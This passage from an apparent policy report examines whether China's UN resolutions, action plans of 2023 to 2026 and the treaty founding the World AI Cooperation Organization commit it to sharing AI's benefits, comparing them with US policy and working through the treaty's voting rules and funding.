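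Paragraph 5 comes closest to a promise to share benefits, since it lists things that a government could hand over. It applies in particular to developed countries and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". China counts itself as a developing country, so it belongs to the second group, in which each government judges for itself whether it is in such a position. Technology transfer under the same paragraph is "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner has to consent and may charge for it, and a company that licenses a model at full price has transferred technology in this sense.

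The Assembly only encouraged China to help, and paragraph 5 sets no minimum. If Zambia's education ministry asked China to train a thousand teachers to use AI and China offered a two-day seminar for thirty, or nothing, Zambia could not point to a breach.

Paragraph 6 is a little different because China could expect to gain from a non-discriminatory business environment, as its companies face American restrictions on chips and investment. On the day of adoption, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role in the process. According to ABC News's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he also attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

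### The American resolution of March 2024

Three months earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a US-led resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or resolution 78/265, also without a vote. Its record lists 123 sponsors, including China and India but not Russia. China joined at the last minute, according to Bloomberg (2024). 103 countries sponsored both resolutions, and four of them (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were among the original sponsors of each. A long list of sponsors is therefore poor evidence that the Global South has sided with China.

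Fu called the two texts complementary and the American one "more general". The American text does cover more subjects. One of its paragraphs lists 17 measures, most of them on safeguards such as testing, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, and another calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The two texts are very close on sharing AI's benefits. The American text opens by resolving to bridge the AI divides between and within countries, and paragraph 1 of the Chinese text repeats that wording and adds capacity building.

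| Question | Resolution 78/311, led by China | Resolution 78/265, led by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must share? | No named country; mainly richer states | No named country; member states in general |
| Who receives? | Developing countries | Developing countries, especially the least developed |
| What? | Training, technology transfer, research, financing | Much the same, plus help in using data and computing power |
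| How much? | No amount | No amount |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing | Nothing |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing |

The American wording is, if anything, firmer. The Assembly calls upon states in resolution 78/265 to assist developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer and financing, whereas in the Chinese text it encourages them to increase both. Diplomats do fight over such verbs, but neither resolution is binding, and the Trump administration's later conduct shows that the firmer wording did little to constrain the United States.

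Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that China's resolution connects AI with national sovereignty. The resolution does not contain the word "sovereignty". Its closest wording is a repeated reference to developing countries' "needs, policies and priorities", and the American text has a similar phrase.

### The Group of Friends

China followed its resolution with the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a forum it co-chairs with Zambia. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of governments interested in the same subject.

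The Group of Friends was established five months after resolution 78/311 passed, so it could not have tabled the resolution with eighty countries and UN entities, as Basu writes it did. The United Nations' *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024) dates the meeting to 3 December 2024, and Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* confirms that the meeting formally established the group. Fu (2025), in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, also says that China tabled the text "together with the core group" and only afterwards set up the Group of Friends with Zambia. Basu probably confused the two groups because their names are similar.

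Representatives of more than 80 countries attended the first meeting, and China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* mentions the United States, Britain and France among them. Attendance shows interest in the subject, and perhaps in China's plans, but it doesn't make a country a member, let alone a donor.

Fu said that by May 2025 China had held two seminars since the resolution, for more than 180 participants from over 40 countries, and that the two chairs had sent other governments a questionnaire about what they expected from the group. He promised regular activities for exchanging policies and knowledge. China and Zambia also hosted a separate meeting with more ambitious aims. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* lists these as helping countries understand AI, bridging divides and enabling countries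 to "equally share the fruits of AI technologies". Taken literally, an equal share would go well beyond the windfall clause, but the meeting lasted under two hours and there was no account of who would provide the benefits or how anyone would measure them.

The group could still be useful to its poorer members. A small country with two or three diplomats working on technology can find out what China offers and ask for it there, which is easier than approaching several ministries in Beijing. The help it gets depends on China's programmes, which China can expand or cut as it likes.

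### The Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration

Outside the UN, governments have issued a joint text at each of the AI summits. In February 2025, China and about 60 other countries signed the Paris summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. According to Basu, Vice President JD Vance made it clear in Paris that the American priority was to win the AI race.

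The signatories gave priority to making AI more accessible in order to reduce digital divides, but a government could sign without offering access to any model or paying for computing power. China signed and the United States refused. This difference was diplomatically important, but it gave a health ministry in Ghana, for example, no claim on either country.

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the summit declaration. The declaration relies on voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The American delegation's purpose in spreading AI had not changed. Basu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as wanting the world to use "the American AI stack", from the chips upwards. The United States could sincerely endorse wider access while pursuing this aim, because selling its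 technology abroad also widens access.

Yao sees a Western retreat at both summits from safety towards development, innovation and investment. This brought the summits closer to the subject of China's resolution. Neither country made a larger commitment as a result, and the shift arguably made agreement easier, because few oppose a declaration in favour of development if nobody has to pay.

### The Global Digital Compact and the proposed fund

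The Global Digital Compact dealt more directly with money. World leaders adopted this set of principles and aims for digital technology at the UN in September 2024, as part of the broader Pact for the Future. China joined the consensus, as did the United States under President Biden. Fu has since said that China's work with the Group of Friends is meant to put the compact into practice, and China's 2025 action plan on AI governance also refers to the compact.

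American policy changed with the administration. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Two months later, only the United States and Argentina voted against the yearly resolution on digital technology for development in a General Assembly committee (UN General Assembly, 2025). The resolution covers digital technology in general, but the vote shows how far the United States had moved from the consensus of 2024.

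The compact led to a new scientific panel, a new global dialogue and a proposal for a fund. A group of experts advising Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended a global fund for AI to help countries that could not otherwise afford computing power, data or training. In the compact, governments asked him to work out "voluntary financing options" that took this idea into account. Guterres has since called for a $3 billion fund.

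Of all the proposals at the UN, this one would come nearest to benefit sharing in the strict sense, because it has a recipient, a purpose and a target. However, no one is obliged to contribute. The target applies to the fund as a whole, and neither China nor the United States accepted a share of it by joining the consensus on the compact. A contribution from either country would be voluntary and would not commit it to contribute again the next year.

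The target for the whole fund is also only about a hundredth of the $309 billion a year owed under the windfall clause in the earlier example. The comparison is a little unfair, because no company today earns enough to owe that much and the fund is meant to help countries now. But like ordinary aid, the fund would not grow with AI profits.

### The Geneva dialogue and later votes

In August 2025 the Assembly set up the two bodies planned in the compact. According to the United Nations, one is a panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, and the other is a dialogue for policy discussion and consensus-building. Neither can impose taxes, allocate resources or issue orders. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

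The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 and, according to Yao, discussed the panel's preliminary findings. China generally supports such talks. At the end of July, Fu said that China would work through the UN on major questions about future AI governance, on principles that included open-source cooperation and "shared benefits" (China Daily, 2026). He was describing how China intends to negotiate. The principle of shared benefits could one day become a clause about money or computing power, but whoever drafted it would have to be willing to specify an amount.

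China has kept sponsoring resolutions on access to technology. CRI's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report from the Chinese state broadcaster, covers the latest, which the General Assembly passed by a large majority in December 2026. The resolution concerns cooperation on the peaceful uses of technology in the context of international security and is not specifically about AI. China first introduced a resolution of this kind in 2021 to object to export controls, and its foreign ministry said after the new vote that technological barriers go against the popular will. Fewer barriers might well help poorer countries buy chips and software. They would also help China, the main target of American chip controls, without obliging it to give away its own technology.

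The consensus of 2024 had broken down by 25 November 2026, when an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance, which supports the panel and the dialogue, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies and approaches, while the European Union objected to it as an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained because no money had been secured for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue.

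## China's own plans for AI cooperation

China could promise as much as it liked in its own plans for AI cooperation, whereas a UN resolution is limited to what other governments will accept. Five such plans appeared between October 2023 and July 2026. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a set of documents that China submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, contains the first three in both Chinese and English. Comparing the two versions is useful because the official English is sometimes firmer than the Chinese.

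### From principles to ten workshops

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 has eleven principles, most of them about safety, ethics and sovereignty. One principle gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI" and calls for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technology as open source, though the verb in the Chinese text is only "encourage". The last principle mentions assistance to developing countries but not who should provide it.

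China uses its firmest language for what other governments should stop doing. It objects to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", Chinese officials' usual description of American sanctions and export controls.

In July 2024 the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a declaration promising to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure". The word "distribution" is unusual in these documents, and it might have led to a rule about which countries should get data centres, but the phrase does not appear in any of the later plans.

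China followed in September 2024 with the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which was meant to carry out resolution 78/311. The plan sets out five goals for the world and ten actions for China. Most of the actions begin with "China is ready to", and they include building joint laboratories, cooperating on developing models and improving data infrastructure with other countries. This wording expresses willingness but does not commit China to any particular project or settle who will pay.

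The Chinese government uses the word "will" for only two of the ten actions: running short and medium-length training programmes for developing countries, and holding ten workshops and seminars, mainly for the same countries, by the end of 2025. The promise of workshops and seminars is the only one in the five texts with a named provider, a number and a deadline. It is a benefit-sharing commitment, but a small one. The two seminars that Fu Cong described in May 2025 drew about 90 people each, so ten of that size would reach about 900. The promise expired at the end of 2025, and none of the later plans has a new figure, though Xi Jinping made separate offers in a speech in July 2026.

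### The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is the best known of the five texts, but its authorship is the least certain. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted it in English on 26 July with a note that the World AI Conference and its High-Level Meeting had published it. No state signed the plan. China later included it in its submission to the UN commission, so it is reasonable to treat it as Chinese policy, but the foreign delegations in Shanghai took on no obligations by attending.

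In the plan's English version, most of the measures in its thirteen points begin with "We need to". The Chinese sentences usually have no subject, which is normal in Chinese official prose, so the translators had to add one. The "we" could still mean the conference, China or everyone.

Point 4 covers infrastructure, including clean power, networks, computing power and data centres. It aims to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" but does not specify who should pay. If a Chinese company built a data centre in Ethiopia at full price, and the Ethiopian government borrowed the money from a Chinese bank, that would advance point 4 as much as a gift would. A very similar sentence in the 2024 plan included the more ambitious aim of helping the Global South "keep up with the pace of AI advancements", which the 2025 plan omits.

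Point 5, on open source, comes closer to actual sharing. It covers shared platforms, the "open sharing of basic resources", and the technical documentation developers need to build on other people's software. But it ends with the free movement of "non-sensitive technology resources", a term the plan doesn't define, so presumably each government decides for itself what qualifies. A translation model for Swahili would hardly be sensitive, but a model that could design weapons or give its owner a large economic lead very probably would be, and a government could withhold it without departing from the plan. The qualification therefore matters most for the systems that ex ante proposals are about.

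In point 11, the conference urges everyone to fulfil the commitments in the Global Digital Compact and to support the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, which cost governments comparatively little. The plan does not mention the proposed global AI fund, which would need billions in contributions.

In Point 12, the main passage on capacity building, the conference encourages "leading countries in AI" to support developing countries through six kinds of activity. The table compares this passage with the previous year's workshop promise.

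| Question | Workshop promise, 2024 | Point 12, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must share? | The Chinese government | No one, though the text encourages "leading countries in AI" |
| Who receives? | Mainly developing countries | Developing countries |
| What? | Workshops and seminars | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, safety-testing platforms, training, industry events, datasets |
| How much? | Ten | No amount |
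| What triggers the duty? | A deadline at the end of 2025 | Nothing |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing |

Point 12 is much broader than the workshop pledge, but recipients would find it harder to hold China to it, because there is no clear measure of whether a leading country has been sufficiently encouraged. Anyone could have checked the workshop pledge by counting the workshops held by the deadline.

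It isn't certain that China would be a provider under Point 12, which divides the world into leading countries and developing ones. China has a claim to be both. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2026 conference, the writer Johanna Costigan calls China's claim to belong to the developing world increasingly strained. China's earlier offers of workshops also suggest that it sees itself as a provider. Still, the drafters wrote "leading countries" where they could have named China.

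The industry events in point 12 are meant for "supply-demand matchmaking", which in practice means introducing sellers to buyers. A trade fair in Nairobi for Chinese cloud companies would qualify, although Kenyan firms would have to pay for anything useful they found there.

### Instructions at home and an appeal abroad

A month after the conference, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), sent its *Opinions* on the "AI Plus" initiative to all ministries and provincial governments. The initiative is a programme to bring AI into every part of the economy. In a short part on international cooperation, the State Council told officials to treat AI as an international public good, push for open-source technology, cooperate abroad on computing power, data and talent, and help countries of the Global South build up their AI capabilities.

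This is firmer than the conference's plan in one respect, because ministries and provinces answer to the State Council, though not to foreign governments. The *Opinions* also set precise domestic targets, such as a penetration rate for new smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The corresponding goal for international cooperation is that China should have "continuously improved" its system for it by 2027, which an official could report as met after almost any activity.

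China turned the same programme into a foreign policy initiative in September 2025, at a meeting on global development. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2025), the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative calls on all countries to use AI in public services, science, industry, culture and education, "in light of their national conditions". The telemedicine for remote regions and shared teaching materials it describes would help poor countries a good deal. But the initiative is mostly advice to other governments on how to use AI once they have it. Unlike the 2024 plan, it has no section on China's own actions, and it has no equivalent of the ten workshops.

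### The eight initiatives of July 2026

The National Development and Reform Commission and other government departments issued the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan on 17 July 2026, during the World AI Conference. Unlike the 2025 plan, it has identifiable government authors. The Beijing News printed the Chinese text, which consists of eight short initiatives.

| Initiative | Main measures |
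|---|---|
| Data | Cross-border data flows, "trusted data spaces" in some fields, shared collections of text in many languages |
| Computing power | Connected facilities, inclusive computing services for developing countries, infrastructure that runs on green energy |
| Open source | International communities, sharing of large models, algorithms and tools, support for local adaptation |
| Applications | Cross-border industry platforms, capacity building in developing countries, AI agents, uses in health, farming and other fields |
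| Talent | Joint training of top specialists, skills certificates, public education, responses to effects on jobs |
| Rules and standards | International standards, coordination of national strategies and rules |
| Safety | Exchange of information on cyber threats, emergency response, research on making AI easier to explain |
| AI for good | Ethical principles, removal of bias, public scientific goods for the Global South |

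The second initiative is the most important change from 2025. Point 4 of the earlier plan covered building infrastructure and supporting countries in general terms, while the new plan explicitly includes providing computing services to developing countries. These services could be more useful than seminars to a university in Dhaka, for example, that has capable engineers but no suitable chips.

The Chinese word for "inclusive" here is *puhui*, which means roughly "of benefit to all" rather than "free". Chinese officials also use it for inclusive finance, which gives small borrowers access to loans but still charges them interest. The university could therefore receive a donation, a discount or just an offer to open an account. The plan doesn't specify a price or an amount of computing power, so its wording would cover anything from a thousand hours on one chip to a national data centre.

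The third initiative is more specific than point 5 of the 2025 plan about what to share. It names general-purpose large models, where the earlier text mentioned only "basic resources" and documentation. It also drops the restriction to non-sensitive technology. But it only promotes sharing and does not oblige any company to publish its best model. The drafters kept a reference to safety rules for open source, which would give the authorities a reason to hold a model back. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, expects stricter rules on what Chinese AI providers can release.

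Near its end, the eighth initiative calls for China to promote cooperation on governing AI research and to "contribute public scientific goods to the Global South", as Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) translates it. The plan does not define such goods. They would seem to include a free dataset on tropical diseases or an open model for forecasting floods, either of which could save lives at little cost to China. The phrase could also cover a few scientific papers, and no particular country can ask for anything under it.

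Costigan calls the line "pointed" and thinks it will matter more to countries that have no leading AI laboratories than to Washington. But she doubts that China would put equality ahead of its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and training data. The 2026 plan includes support for local innovation based on open models, but it is hard to imagine Beijing helping Taiwan build its model.

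Chinese commentators made larger claims about the plan. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, told Global Times that it puts into practice the proposals China made at the conference and would keep technology from serving commercial interests alone (*China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development*, 2026). A vice president of MiniMax, a listed company, said the company would help the benefits of AI reach more countries, but the plan does not require it to do so.

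The 2026 plan is less detailed than its name suggests. It has no budget, deadlines, list of recipient countries or division of tasks among the ministries, and it lacks even the one number that the 2024 plan had. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a list of tasks for WAICO, the new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, which may explain the missing details, although the plan does not name WAICO. If that is right, the amounts would have to come from WAICO's budget and projects.

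### "International public good" and "shared benefits"

In economics, a public good is something that no one can stop others from using, and one person's use of it leaves no less for everyone else. A lighthouse is the usual example. The Chinese expression *guoji gonggong chanpin* literally means "international public product", and officials apply it more loosely to things that a country provides for everyone to use. They also apply it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of railways, ports and other projects abroad, although host countries must repay the loans behind many of them.

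Only some of what China offers in AI fits the economist's definition of a public good. Published model weights come close, since one more download leaves no less for anyone else and the developer can hardly take the copies back. Computing power fits poorly, because two laboratories cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once and the provider can shut either of them out. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told the Global Times that the 2026 plan positions AI as a global public good, with computing services for developing countries as a key focus. Those services are among the parts of the plan that least fit the economist's definition.

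Official texts also differ on whether AI is already an international public good. In English, the 2025 plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese text says *ye keyi shi*, "can also be", and the independent translation by Sinocism (2025), a newsletter on Chinese politics, similarly has "can also serve as". *Global cooperation in AI highlighted* (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025) reports that Xi used "should be" in a message to an industry fair that September. The 2026 plan is supposed to advance the same idea, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026).

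The Chinese versions express a possibility or a wish, but someone reading only the English could take the 2025 plan to mean that everyone already has some claim on AI. The wording "can be" fits current practice better than "is", because Chinese companies own their models and charge for many of their services.

"Shared benefits" also translates two different Chinese words. In the 2023 initiative, the word is *gongxiang*, "sharing", from the diplomatic formula of consulting, building and sharing together. In the 2024 plan, it is *puhui*, the word later used for the computing services. *Gongxiang* suggests that those who take part in a project also enjoy its results, while *puhui* suggests that something reaches ordinary people or poorer countries. Neither word implies dividing money. A Chinese company that sells a Kenyan hospital a good diagnostic tool at a low price shares benefits in both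 senses while keeping all the revenue.

### Profits and very powerful AI

None of the five texts mentions company profits or what should happen if AI makes one country or company enormously rich. The closest term is "dividends", which appears in the 2024 plan and again in the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative. In the 2024 plan, the Chinese word is *hongli*, which here means a general economic gain rather than a payment to shareholders. The same word is used in "demographic dividend", the boost an economy gets from having many people of working age. The plan aims to release such gains through cooperation on industry and supply chains, but it has no rule for dividing them.

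In the *Opinions* of August 2025, the State Council encourages experiments with "revenue sharing" to reward those who contribute data for AI. This modest measure is meant to increase the supply of data, and it appears among the policies for developing China's own AI industry. The part on global cooperation contains no comparable measure, even though Chinese developers may well earn money from data that people abroad produce.

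The plans refer to very powerful AI only indirectly, and only as a danger. The 2023 initiative states that AI must always remain under human control, and the later plans repeatedly mention safety and controllability. Xi went further in his speech at the 2026 conference, where he referred to "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, believes this was his first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. These passages concern keeping such systems safe, and the plans don't specify who would own what the systems produce.

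China published all five texts before anyone knew who would control the most advanced AI, so the timing suited an ex ante commitment. However, none of the texts ties what China gives to what it gains from AI.

### The American plan of the same week

The United States published its own strategy, sharply different in tone, three days before the Shanghai plan of July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Foreign countries feature mainly as allies and customers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the plan's aim to export American hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

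Trump signed an executive order to carry this out. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the order directs the Secretary of Commerce to set up a programme for complete export packages, from hardware to applications for healthcare, education and farming. The Commerce Department launched the programme that October, as Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* reports. Unlike point 12 of the Chinese plan, the order names an official who has to act, but that official's task is to help American companies sell abroad.

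Neither plan contains a benefit-sharing commitment when judged by the six questions. The Chinese plan does make helping developing countries an aim in its own right, and it does not call for them to join an alliance. But the two policies are more alike commercially than their language suggests. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis of the export programme, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wanted complete packages because of Chinese competition. He said governments in the Global South often struggled to make sense of the many American products, while Chinese companies sold them packages that were ready to use and easy to understand.

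## The treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization

The agreement that founds WAICO does not require any member to share its AI, or its earnings from AI, with any other member. A binding Chinese promise to share the benefits of AI would most likely appear in this agreement, because a state takes on legal duties when it ratifies a treaty but not when it sponsors a UN resolution or publishes a plan. The agreement does require members to pay towards the organisation's budget every year, and a member that leaves still owes whatever it has not paid.

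### From a proposal to 38 signatures

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, in a speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the idea as part of a Chinese effort to make AI development and governance more open and fair. Xi Jinping took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

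Representatives of 29 states, including China, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, almost a year after Li's speech. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also names deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and a senior official from the Russian president's office. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO is not a UN agency.

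Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Dominica signed on 30 July, and CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, reported the other seven signings a day later. Five of those seven countries signed in front of an assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy.

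| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Zambia, Cameroon, Mozambique, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
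| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, one more country had joined, bringing the number of founding members to 38, according to the Chinese government. A Chinese exchange centre estimated that the first 37 account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone has about a sixth of the world's people. SESEC says most of the members have limited technology of their own.

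None of the 37 countries on the list belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are also absent. The missing countries include France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which Dennis and colleagues thought were the most likely to reach the frontier of AI later. Every G7 government had sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on capacity building, which placed no obligations on its sponsors.

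Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the main articles of the agreement in a published commentary. He doubts that the EU will ever be interested, since it has its own AI law, and thinks the founders had Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America in mind. He also mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. That fits only partly, because the BRICS members India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list.

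### One ratification of the three required

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. The decision is a single sentence and attaches no reservation. Ratification took China less than four months, which Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, presented as proof that the country acts quickly on AI governance.

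Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that China was the first to do so and that WAICO was still taking shape, according to Xinhua. Economic Daily mentioned no other ratification on 15 November, so the agreement was apparently not yet in force by then.

A country can therefore be called a "founding member" before it has to do what the treaty requires. Under the general law of treaties, a government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is obliged only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Until Kenya ratifies, for instance, it has no vote in WAICO and no contribution to pay.

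Many signatories may take years to ratify the treaty. The International Organization for Mediation, another body China initiated, had 48 signatories on its first anniversary in October 2026, but only 18 had become contracting states, according to China Daily's *Intl mediation platform turns one, shows results* (2026). At the same rate, WAICO would have about 14 full members from its 38 signatories. European governments have been slower still. The Council of Europe concluded a convention on AI and human rights in 2024, and Magliveras found in 2026 that no state had ratified it.

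### What WAICO is for

According to Magliveras, Article 2 gives the organisation four purposes. Members are to develop AI in a way that puts people at the centre and makes it available to all, and to build an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for its development. They are also to narrow the gap between countries "by promoting greater accessibility" of AI technologies and services, and to deal with the risks of AI together.

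The third of these is the closest to benefit sharing, but its wording is "promoting" access. A government can promote access for years, with conferences and reports, without increasing the number of people who can use a good model. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, instead uses "increasing access", which could be measured.

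Under Article 3, WAICO works only on civilian AI and has six functions:

- running a platform that matches supply with demand among member states
- international cooperation on capacity building
- coordinating national AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- scientific and technical cooperation, including joint work on open-source AI
- promoting global AI governance in line with the UN's work
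- cooperating with other international organisations

WAICO's limit to civilian AI could exclude some of the largest possible gains. If very advanced AI made China far stronger militarily, WAICO's remit would not cover that advantage, however the members interpreted "available to all".

The ministry's notice of the signing lists "shared benefits" among WAICO's principles. The Chinese word, *gongxiang*, comes from the same diplomatic formula used in the 2023 initiative. In November, Guo went a little further and said that WAICO's work with the Global South should let every country share in the opportunities and dividends of AI. The word for "dividends" was again *hongli*, which refers to general economic gain, as it did in the earlier plans. Guo was describing the organisation's aims as a spokesman, and his remark adds nothing to its members' obligations.

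### How a matching platform would work

WAICO has not yet built its matching platform, so any account of how it will work is partly inference. Xinhua reported three days after the signing that the platform should help countries combine their strengths and produce practical projects. The 2025 action plan had used the same idea for trade events, and the agreement makes matching a permanent function of an international organisation.

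Suppose Zambia's agriculture ministry wants a phone application that recognises maize diseases from a photograph, answers in Bemba and works offline. It registers this need with WAICO. The staff look for suppliers in other member states and find a company in Hangzhou with a suitable image model and a university in Brazil with a collection of photographs of diseased maize. They introduce the three parties, who then negotiate the price, data ownership and responsibility for repairs. If they cannot agree, for instance because the price is too high, Zambia gets the introductions but no application.

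The platform would give buyers and sellers information they may lack. A small ministry may not know which products exist or whether the seller is reliable, and a company in Hangzhou may not know what the ministry needs. Several small countries with similar needs might also use the platform to buy computing power together at a lower price. None of this requires generosity, so the platform can keep working when donors lose interest.

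A market, unlike a duty to give, responds to what buyers can pay rather than what recipients need. A ministry that needs help with diseased maize but has no budget therefore has no demand in the market sense. Suppliers on the platform can refuse requests, and WAICO has no models or chips of its own to offer instead. Article 3 also limits the matching to member states. Because the American companies are outside, most of the strong suppliers would be Chinese, so the platform could bring Chinese companies many customers. According to Xinhua, joining does not affect members' cooperation with third parties, so they can still buy elsewhere.

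### Two organs and an open door

Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council takes decisions under Article 6, and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its chair at a yearly plenary session, taking fair regional balance into account. Magliveras notes that the agreement doesn't define the chair's powers, presumably leaving them to the Council's rules of procedure. The Council may set up further bodies and admit observers, so it could later create a benefit-sharing fund or committee, but the agreement itself creates neither.

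Article 10 opens membership to every state, including the United States, without conditions, though the Council must approve each application. A member can withdraw under Article 17 by giving written notice that names a withdrawal date at least a year ahead. Withdrawal doesn't cancel the member's existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions.

### How many votes a decision takes

The members try to decide everything by consensus. If that fails "after every effort", Article 7 allows two thirds of the members present and voting to decide, provided at least two thirds of all members attend the session. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision among 29 members, and one vote among three, but both figures are right only if at least one attending member abstains.

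Two thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so at least 20 must attend. If all 20 vote, two thirds is 13.33, and a decision needs 14 votes in favour. The minimum falls to 13 only if one of the 20 abstains and abstentions don't count, which leaves 19 voters. A quorum of 19 would also make 13 votes enough, but it would not meet the treaty's minimum.

Treaties commonly exclude abstentions when counting votes. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, which founded an intergovernmental body for environmentally sustainable growth, defines members present and voting as those who vote yes or no. The table assumes that WAICO will do the same and that abstaining members still count towards the quorum.

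| Full members | Present | Abstaining | Votes in favour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 0 | 20 |
| 29 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 1 | 13 |
| 29 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 14 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With three members, two make a quorum. If both vote, both must agree, since one out of two is only half. If one abstains, the other's vote suffices, but a formal vote would rarely be necessary then, because consensus usually means that nobody objects, and a member willing to abstain has presumably decided not to object. If WAICO counted abstentions as votes, a decision would always need 14 votes in favour with 20 members present, and both members' votes with two present.

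Magliveras's larger worry still applies after the correction. Until more of the 38 states that have signed up ratify the treaty, two of them could run the organisation. He thinks the drafters set the threshold so low to let WAICO start early, and that its future will be in doubt if few other states follow.

China has no veto under these rules. If 29 members all attend and vote, blocking a decision takes ten votes. If there are only three members, the other two could meet and decide without China. The lack of a veto will matter if the members ever want a rule that costs China money.

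### Who pays for WAICO

Under Article 9, WAICO has three sources of income: yearly contributions from its members, gifts, and "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects".

The Council sets the yearly contributions. It starts from each country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and may also consider a member's level of development and what it can afford. The Postal Union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. In such a system, each class carries a number of units, and the price of one unit is the budget divided by the total number of units. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the Postal Union model.

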